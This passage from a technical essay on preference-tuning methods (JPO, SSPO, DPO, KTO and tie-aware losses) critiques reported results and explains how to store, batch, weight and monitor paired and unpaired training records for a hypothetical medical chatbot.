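| SFT | 43.8 | 57.4 |
| DPO | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| KTO | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| JPO | 72.9 | 75.0 |

JPO had about twice as many comparisons as DPO in these runs because it used both kinds of judgement. In a fairer test on summaries, a mixture of the two kinds, the same size as DPO's dataset, scored 71.9 per cent. Comparisons between different prompts alone scored 71.7 per cent, so pairs of answers to the same prompt were not essential. Increasing the number of these comparisons from 4,000 to 9,000 changed the result by less than a percentage point.

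People agree slightly less often when comparing responses to different prompts. On summaries, two annotators agreed 62 per cent of the time on these comparisons and 69 per cent of the time when the prompt was the same. When annotators compared a response that had won its original pair with one that had lost a different pair, they failed to prefer the earlier winner 48 per cent of the time. This is evidence against treating every preferred response as good and every rejected one as bad, as KTO does when it splits pairs.

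JPO still needs someone to compare the records, which is awkward for the medical chatbot. Two answers from doctors may both be excellent, yet the loss pushes one of them down. Comparing a medical answer with a refusal is harder still. Bansal and colleagues warn that very different prompts, such as requests for a recipe and for help stealing a neighbour's wifi, may bias annotators towards one kind of answer. They suggest comparing only records with similar prompts.

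One experiment paired preferred responses with rejected responses to other prompts, so it needed no new judgements. The resulting model beat DPO by 1.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. A team could combine its positive-only and negative-only examples in the same way, by pairing doctors' answers with user-reported harmful answers to similar questions.

### SSPO's imaginary partner

SSPO compares each unpaired answer with an imaginary response whose reward sits exactly on the boundary between good and bad. The reward comes from SimPO:

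r(x, y) = (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens, and Lee and colleagues set β to 10. An answer whose tokens have an average log-probability of −1 therefore has a reward of −10. For real pairs the loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l − 2), where 2 is the target gap between the two rewards.

Each training step handles a batch of pairs and unpaired answers as follows:

1. Calculate the reward of every response in the batch.
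2. Estimate how the rewards of preferred and rejected responses are distributed, by placing a small bell curve on each reward and adding the curves up.
3. Find the threshold δ that would misclassify the fewest responses, and smooth it over earlier batches.
4. Give each unpaired answer a *pseudo-label*: winning if its reward is above δ, losing otherwise.
5. Add the loss on the pairs to the loss on the unpaired answers, which is −½ log σ(r − δ) for a winning answer and −½ log σ(δ − r) for a losing one.

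The factor of ½ reflects an assumption that half of the unpaired answers are good. It scales the loss on each class and is also used to calculate δ. With 6,113 pairs, changing the assumed share to 10 or 90 per cent lowered Mistral's win rate from 30.0 to about 25.6.

Suppose preferred responses in the pairs have an average reward of −8 and rejected ones −12, each with a standard deviation of 2. The best threshold is then −10, and it misclassifies 16 per cent of each group. Lee and colleagues prove that some threshold separates the two groups completely with high probability, but their proof requires a much wider gap. For 611 pairs and 95 per cent confidence, it requires the two averages to be about nine standard deviations apart, compared with two here. The proof also covers only the responses in the pairs, and unpaired answers may come from a quite different source.

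This matters because the reward measures how predictable an answer is to the current model. Suppose the team paid a doctor for a precise answer that contains unfamiliar drug names and has an average log-probability of −1.2 per token. Its reward is −12, so SSPO labels it losing and lowers its probability. A fluent answer with the wrong dose might average −0.6, which gives a reward of −6 and a winning label.

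Answers near the threshold receive the strongest push. The weight on a winning answer is proportional to σ(δ − r), which is 0.5 at the threshold and 0.02 when the reward is 4 above it. The paper's discussion of the gradient describes a strong push for answers far above the threshold, but its formula gives a weak one. Training therefore pushes down a doctor's answer just below the threshold about as hard as it pushes up one just above it.

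To limit the damage from early mistakes, SSPO starts with the pairs and gradually shifts towards the unpaired data. The loss on the pairs has weight γ and the loss on the unpaired data has weight 1 − γ, with

γ = max(γ_min, e^(−λτ))

where τ counts training steps. The minimum is the share of pairs in the data, which is 2.9 per cent for 611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired answers. For Mistral, λ was 0.001. Two passes through the data in batches of 64 take about 670 updates, by which time γ has fallen only to 0.51. It would need about 3,560 steps to reach the minimum, so the shift is only half complete unless the software counts the smaller batches within each update separately. The schedule made little difference in any case. Fixing γ at 0.5 gave a win rate of 26.0 per cent, compared with 26.7 with the schedule.

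### Where SSPO's gain comes from

In SSPO's main result, Mistral-7B trained on 611 pairs from UltraFeedback and 20,786 unpaired answers from UltraChat reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7 per cent, against 18.2 per cent for SPA, the best of the main baselines. But DPO, ORPO and SimPO trained on the pairs alone. An appendix reports the missing comparison, in which DPO and SimPO also train with an SFT loss on the same UltraChat answers.

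| Method | Trains directly on the UltraChat answers | 611 pairs | 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| SimPO | No | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| SimPO plus SFT | Yes | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| DPO plus SFT | Yes | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SSPO | Yes | 26.7 | 30.0 |

With 611 pairs, adding the SFT loss raised DPO's score by 9.5 points, and SSPO scored only 0.2 points higher than that. Almost all of SSPO's apparent advantage over DPO therefore comes from training on the extra answers. Lee and colleagues argue that SSPO does better because it distinguishes good unpaired answers from bad ones. SSPO's uncorrected win rate was about one point higher at both sizes, so this could provide a small benefit, but the results don't support a large one.

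The amount of training also differed. SSPO made two passes through more than 21,000 records with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. DPO made one pass through 611 pairs, or about ten updates, with a learning rate one-twentieth as large. With so few updates, the DPO model probably stayed close to its starting point, even though the researchers searched over learning rates.

According to the paper, its starting models had already been fine-tuned on UltraChat, so the extra answers may not have been new to the SSPO model or the SFT variants. Part of the gain could then come from restoring a style that the AlpacaEval judge scores highly. One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. When asked how to sew on a button, the SSPO model gives numbered instructions much like those in a similar UltraChat answer, a result that ordinary imitation could also produce.

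The advantage also varied between models. With 611 pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 14.8 per cent with SSPO and 14.9 per cent with SSRM. With ten times as many pairs, SSPO led by 4 points. In a medical test with 1,093 pairs and 20,479 unpaired answers, plain DPO had the best length-controlled score on the Mistral-based model.

A small synthetic experiment raises a further doubt about where SSPO gets its information. The task was to prefer short words to long ones, and in one version the researchers reversed half of the training labels. Labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about the preference, yet SSPO reached 75.7 per cent accuracy with ten such pairs and 56.3 per cent with 100. The useful signal in the ten-pair case must have come from somewhere other than the labels, perhaps from the unpaired examples or the choice of which checkpoint to keep.

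The printed algorithm may explain the close match with SFT. It estimates the threshold from raw rewards, which are always negative and often around −10, but compares it with rewards rescaled to an average of about zero. Code that followed these steps literally would label almost every unpaired answer as winning, and SSPO would become a self-limiting form of SFT. This doesn't happen if the software rescales the rewards before estimating the threshold. Counting the losing labels during a run would show whether the problem occurs.

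The medical chatbot team already knows that the doctors' answers are good, so it could label them all as winning and use the threshold only to pseudo-label unreviewed answers in the chat logs. A doctor should still check a sample of those answers from each side of the threshold, because a predictable answer can contain the wrong dose.

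## Data formats and batches that carry both kinds of record

Training software usually infers the loss for a record from the record's fields. The file format therefore determines whether a doctor's answer reaches the right loss, the wrong loss or none. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the documentation for its training library TRL, defines three layouts that matter for mixed data.

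| Layout | Fields | TRL trainers that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-completion | Prompt, completion | SFT |
| Preference | Prompt, chosen, rejected | DPO, ORPO, CPO, KTO, BCO |
| Unpaired preference | Prompt, completion, true or false label | KTO, BCO |

No TRL trainer accepts all three. The DPO trainer can add an SFT loss, but every record still needs a rejected response. The KTO trainer comes closest, because a developer can label each doctor's answer "true" and add it to pairs already split. According to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the data should in theory include both good and bad responses, but some users have trained successfully on only one kind.

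OpenPipe, a fine-tuning service, accepts mixed data in a single file. Each row holds a conversation that ends with the assistant's answer, and may also have a `rejected_message` field (OpenPipe, *uploading data*). OpenPipe's *DPO Quick Start* explains that rows with this field go to preference tuning and the rest go to SFT. The training settings show the number of rows of each kind, which is worth checking because a misspelt field name could turn every pair into an SFT example.

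This format has no place for a negative-only example. A user-reported answer would have to go in the main conversation, where SFT would train the model to imitate it. But when a person or a model rewrites an answer, OpenPipe can pair the rewrite with the original as the rejected response. If doctors corrected the reported answers, the team could turn its negative-only examples into pairs this way.

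Software can also ignore a label that is present. An example in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* loads the dataset that the KTO guide uses, without removing the completions labelled bad. As written, it would apparently train the model to imitate both good and bad completions.

### A shared schema

The chatbot team could store all its records in one format with five fields: the prompt, a response, an optional rejected response, a label and a source tag. The three records below are a refusal pair, a doctor's answer and a user-reported answer.

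```
{"prompt": "How can I get opioids without a prescription?",
 "response": "I can't help with that, but a doctor can discuss pain relief with you.",
 "rejected": "Some websites sell them without asking questions.",
 "label": "good", "source": "refusal_pairs"}

{"prompt": "How much paracetamol can an adult take?",
 "response": "An adult may take 500 mg every six hours.",
 "rejected": null, "label": "good", "source": "doctors"}

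{"prompt": "I have a stomach ulcer. Is ibuprofen safe for me?",
 "response": "Yes, it is safe for everyone.",
 "rejected": null, "label": "bad", "source": "user_reports"}
```

The label describes the response on its own, not in comparison with the rejected one. If a reviewer has established only that one refusal is better than another, the label should be null. The pair can then be used for the preference term without also training the model to imitate a mediocre refusal.

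The following pseudocode gives each record its loss and sets absent terms to zero.

```
for each record r in the batch:
    has_pair = (r.rejected is not null)
    if not has_pair and r.label is null: stop with an error

    pref = −log σ(margin(r))                     if has_pair, else 0
    nll  = −log π_θ(r.response | r.prompt) / tokens(r.response)

if r.label is "good", else 0
    bad  = −log σ(−β · log_ratio(r.response))    if r.label is "bad"

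and not has_pair, else 0

    r.type = "pair" if has_pair, else r.label
    r.loss = pref + λ[r.source] · nll + bad

batch_loss = sum over the types t present in the batch:
             w[t] · average of r.loss over records of type t
```

The refusal pair contributes a preference term and an NLL term, the doctor's answer contributes only an NLL term, and the reported answer contributes only the `bad` term. The `bad` term is the zero-reward loss in reverse, so it lowers the reported answer's probability. Any of the pointwise losses could replace it.

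With the source tag, the team can use a smaller λ for refusals than for doctors' answers, remove one source and retrain, or keep answers with edited doses apart from real ones.

Training software processes a batch as one array, so a record without a rejected response needs filler text in that position. The code must exclude the loss term computed from the filler. Multiplying that term by zero is not always enough, because an undefined value multiplied by zero is still undefined. The average must also count only the records that have the term, since dividing the sum of eight preference losses by a batch size of 64 would reduce their weight to an eighth of what it should be.

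### Storing the prompt separately

TRL also accepts preference records with no prompt field, in which both completions begin with the prompt. A function described in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* recovers the prompt by finding the longest opening that the two share. If the answers also begin alike, this can put part of the answer in the prompt. For example, if a plain-text pair contains the doctor's "An adult may take 500 mg" and an edited copy with "5,000 mg", the recovered prompt would include "An adult may take 5". DPO's margin would hardly change, because the shared words cancel, but an NLL term would train the model only on what follows the first digit of the dose.

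Storing the prompt separately matters for positive-only examples too. With prompt-completion records, TRL's SFT trainer computes the loss only on the completion by default. If the team stored a 300-token question and a 40-token answer as one block of text, the trainer could not separate them, and the question would supply 88 per cent of the tokens in the loss.

### Converting pairs into single responses

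A developer who wants to use KTO, or who doubts some of the comparisons, may need to convert pairs into other layouts. The choice of layout matters most when the ratings are close, such as when one response in a pair is rated 9 out of 10 and the other 8.

| Conversion | Result | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pair | 9 preferred to 8 | Both answers are good |
| Split by position | 9 good, 8 bad | The second answer is good |
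| Split by rating, with 7 or more as good | Both good | The first answer is better |
| Demote to positive-only | 9 good | The second answer and the comparison |

Splitting by position labels the answer rated 8 "bad", and it would label an answer rated 3 "good" if the other answer in the pair were rated 2. DPO would also lower the probability of the answer rated 8, so the team should question such a narrow preference under either loss.

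Hugging Face warns about both mistakes and recommends checking each completion's absolute rating before splitting a pair. The KTO trainer splits pairs automatically, labelling every chosen completion true and every rejected one false, so a developer who supplies pairs directly should check the ratings first.

TRL's function for splitting pairs copies any extra fields to both new records, so both would keep the source tag and pair identifier, and the team could later rebuild the pairs. Each response's rating needs its own field, because a combined field would be copied to both records without showing which rating belonged to which response.

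A team can also use the identifier to keep both halves of a pair in the same split. If a random split separates them, the model is tested on a prompt it saw in training. OpenPipe assigns about 90 per cent of rows to training and the rest to testing unless each row specifies its own split, so teams with several records per prompt should set the split themselves.

Conversion in the other direction is harder. TRL has no standard conversion from prompt-completion or unpaired records to preference pairs, because those records don't compare two answers to the same prompt. To turn a doctor's answer into an unpaired record, the developer only has to add a "good" label, but must first decide that the answer deserves it.

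### Ties between responses

Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) report in *DPL* that GPT-4 rates the two responses equally in about 17 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs. In a version with 61,000 pairs, that would be around 10,000 comparisons with little or no preference. People might still prefer one of the answers, but equal GPT-4 scores are not a sound basis for labelling a winner for DPO training.

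Nath and colleagues keep these records but switch off some of the loss terms for them. Their objective combines an NLL term on the preferred response, a preference term without a reference model, and a penalty on the rejected response. They count a response as accepted if it scores at least 7, rejected if it scores below 4, and partially accepted in between. The table shows their weights applied to some example ratings.

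| Ratings | NLL on preferred | Preference term | Penalty on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 9 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 and 5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pair rated 9 and 8 becomes a positive-only example, and neither response in the pair rated 3 and 2 is a target for imitation. But fixed thresholds produce some odd results. Ratings of 9 and 7 switch off the preference term, while ratings of 7 and 6 leave it at 0.75, even though the gap between 9 and 7 is twice as large.

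The penalty is −log(1 − π_θ(y_l|x)). If π_θ(y_l|x) were the probability of the whole response, the penalty would have almost no effect, since a log-probability of −42 is a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. The software presumably uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as ORPO does. For a 40-token response with that log-probability, the mean is 0.35 and the penalty is 0.43.

Nath and colleagues tested whether ties, or equally rated pairs, are useful by training Phi-3-mini, a small language model, with and without them. They compared the results with four other methods on two datasets, using a reward model as the judge. Removing the ties lowered the average win rate by about 1.5 percentage points for one version of their method and 3.7 for the other. This supports keeping tied records, although the models trained without them also had less data. The test doesn't show how much of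 the benefit came from the specific weights, which the researchers chose after a limited search.

Ties can also stay in the preference loss if the model of human choice allows for them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry model with either of two older extensions, one by Rao and Kupper and one by Davidson. In Davidson's model, the probability of a tie is

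P(tie) = ν / (e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2) + ν)

where m is the margin and ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 1, the probability is 0.33 at a margin of zero and 0.24 at a margin of 2, so training on a tied pair pulls the margin towards zero. In translation and summarisation, adding ties to ordinary DPO made the models worse, but these variants could use them without the same loss of performance.

The two approaches keep different information. A tie in Davidson's model signals to the policy that two responses are equal in quality, but not whether that quality is high or low. Converting the pair to a positive-only example keeps information about the quality of one response but discards the comparison. If two medical answers are both excellent, the team would probably gain more from training the policy to imitate them than from recording a tie, but it should not do so if both are poor.

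### Combining records in a batch

Suppose a batch contains 8 refusal pairs and 56 doctors' answers, each response has 40 tokens, and β = 0.1. The pairs have only a preference term, while the doctors' answers have an NLL term averaged over tokens, with λ = 1. At the start of training, DPO gives each preferred response a weight of 0.05, and the NLL term gives each doctor's answer a weight of 0.025. The table shows these weights after averaging over all 64 records, and after averaging within each type and adding the two averages.

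| Averaging | One preferred refusal | All 8 | One doctor's answer | All 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per record | 0.00078 | 0.006 | 0.00039 | 0.022 |
| Per type | 0.00625 | 0.050 | 0.00045 | 0.025 |

The doctors' answers together have 3.5 times the weight of the preferred refusals with per-record averaging, and half their weight with per-type averaging. The ratio changes by a factor of seven because there are seven answers from doctors for every preference pair.

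This imbalance can be hard to see in the loss. If the doctors' answers have an average NLL of 1 per token, the batch starts with a per-record loss of 0.962, and learning the preferences perfectly would reduce it by only 0.087. The per-type loss starts at 1.693, and the preference term accounts for 0.693 of that.

Per-type averaging lets the developer set the balance between record types through weights rather than leaving it to the number of records, though the chosen balance may still be wrong. KTO's class weights serve a similar purpose for good and bad responses.

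Per-type averaging works best when every batch has a fixed share of each type. The chatbot's training data has 1,000 pairs and 19,000 doctors' answers, so a random batch of 64 contains about three pairs on average. Around 4 per cent of batches would contain no pairs, and 13 per cent would contain only one. In a batch with one pair, that pair would receive the entire weight of the preference term, making the gradient noisy.

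When one type of record is scarce, fixed shares mean either repeating it or leaving some of the other type unused. At 8 pairs and 56 answers per batch, one pass through the doctors' answers takes about 340 batches and uses each pair 2.7 times. Stopping after one pass through the pairs would leave 12,000 doctors' answers unused. The team could instead use four pairs per batch and increase the weight on their average loss, but each estimate of the preference gradient would then be noisier.

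Levanter's *Dataset Format Reference* describes a data loader that mixes language-model datasets according to weights that can change during training. A loader like this could begin with more pairs and gradually increase the share of single answers. If the work is spread over eight processors, each should receive one pair and seven answers written by doctors, because a processor without any pairs could distort the average.

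The order of the file can also matter. Hugging Face requires sequential sampling for the standard KTO loss because the loss estimates its baseline from mismatched records in the same batch. If the file listed all the refusals before the doctors' answers, most batches would contain only one type. The team should interleave the records before training and put at least four in each processor's batch, the minimum Hugging Face recommends for a reasonable baseline.

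Filtering can also change the mix. Fireworks AI, a model-training platform, skips a DPO pair if either response makes the record too long, so the filter can discard a short, useful preferred response because the rejected one rambles. If the preferred response is good on its own, the team could keep it as a positive-only example, then recheck the share of each record type.

### Normalising for length

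When a batch contains two doctors' answers, one of 40 tokens and one of 400, length normalisation determines how much weight each gets in the loss. If the software sums the NLL over every token, the longer answer contributes 400 of the 440 terms, or 91 per cent. Dividing the total by 440 reduces the loss but doesn't change that share. Averaging within each answer first gives the two answers equal weight, but each token in the short answer then counts ten times as much as a token in the long one.

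Giving each answer equal weight prevents a few long records from dominating, but it also reduces the weight of each medical fact in a detailed answer. Neither this nor weighting answers by length is always right. The pseudocode averages within each answer because the team pays doctors per complete answer, not per word.

NVIDIA's *nemo_microservices.types.customization.dpo_parameters* lets developers choose separately whether to average the preference and SFT losses over tokens. Both use sums by default. Averaging the preference loss changes the effect of a given β. In the worked pair with log-ratios of −5 and −25, the margin is 2 with β = 0.1. If both responses have 40 tokens, averaging reduces the margin to 0.05, and β would have to be 4 to restore it.

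Changing only one setting also unbalances the losses. If the developer averages the preference term but keeps β at 0.1 and still sums the SFT term, a 40-token response has an initial preference weight of 0.00125. With λ = 1, its supervised weight is 800 times as large.

Fireworks AI sums log-probabilities for DPO, while AReaL's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* describes a version of IPO that averages them, with a target gap of 1/(2β) per token. With β = 0.1, the target is 5 per token, or a total gap of 200 for two 40-token responses. Without averaging, the target for the total gap would be 5, so a developer moving between libraries can't safely copy β alone.

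### Monitoring each type of record

Combined logs can hide problems in a mixed batch. Suppose the log-ratio falls by 5 for each of the eight preferred refusals and rises by 3 for each of the 56 doctors' answers. The average over all good responses rises by 2, even though every preferred refusal has become less likely. The team should log each type of record separately, and each source too if it has enough records.

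A rising margin is not enough to show that training is going well, because the margin can rise while preferred responses lose probability. In KTO on unpaired data, the margin may also be the difference between the average reward of doctors' answers and that of bad refusals, so it can rise without any improvement on either kind of prompt. Hugging Face does describe a rising margin as a sign that a KTO model is producing better responses, and Fireworks AI recommends monitoring the margin during DPO.

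| What to log | Reading | Likely explanation or next check |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of preferred refusals | Falls while the margin rises | Likelihood displacement; sample new answers to see what gained probability |
| Log-ratio of doctors' answers | Falls | Preference training is interfering with imitation |
| Margin on refusal pairs | Stays near zero | The preference term is too weak, or the pairs are contradictory or nearly tied |
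| Margin on refusal pairs | Rises very quickly | The responses may differ in an easy, superficial way |
| Held-out NLL of doctors' answers | Rises while training NLL falls | The model is memorising the training answers |
| Held-out NLL of preferred refusals | Rises while the held-out margin improves | The model ranks the pairs correctly but is less likely to write the preferred refusals |
| Length of new medical answers | Falls towards the length of refusals | Refusal training may be affecting ordinary questions |
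| Length of new refusals | Rises towards the length of medical answers | The doctors' style may be spreading to refusals |

The held-out NLL should be averaged per token, so that a change in the mix of long and short answers isn't mistaken for learning. Response length has to be measured on newly sampled answers, since the lengths in the dataset never change. The team can also use these samples to check whether the refusals are appropriate and the doses correct, which it can't determine from any of the logged numbers.

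NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* explains how to name several validation sets, which the library logs separately. Hugging Face's TRL DPO trainer also accepts several evaluation sets, but they must have the same format as the training data, so doctors' answers don't fit directly. For evaluation, the team can copy each doctor's answer into both the chosen and rejected fields. The margin will always be zero, but the log-probability and implicit reward of the chosen response will still show whether the doctor's answer is becoming more or less likely.
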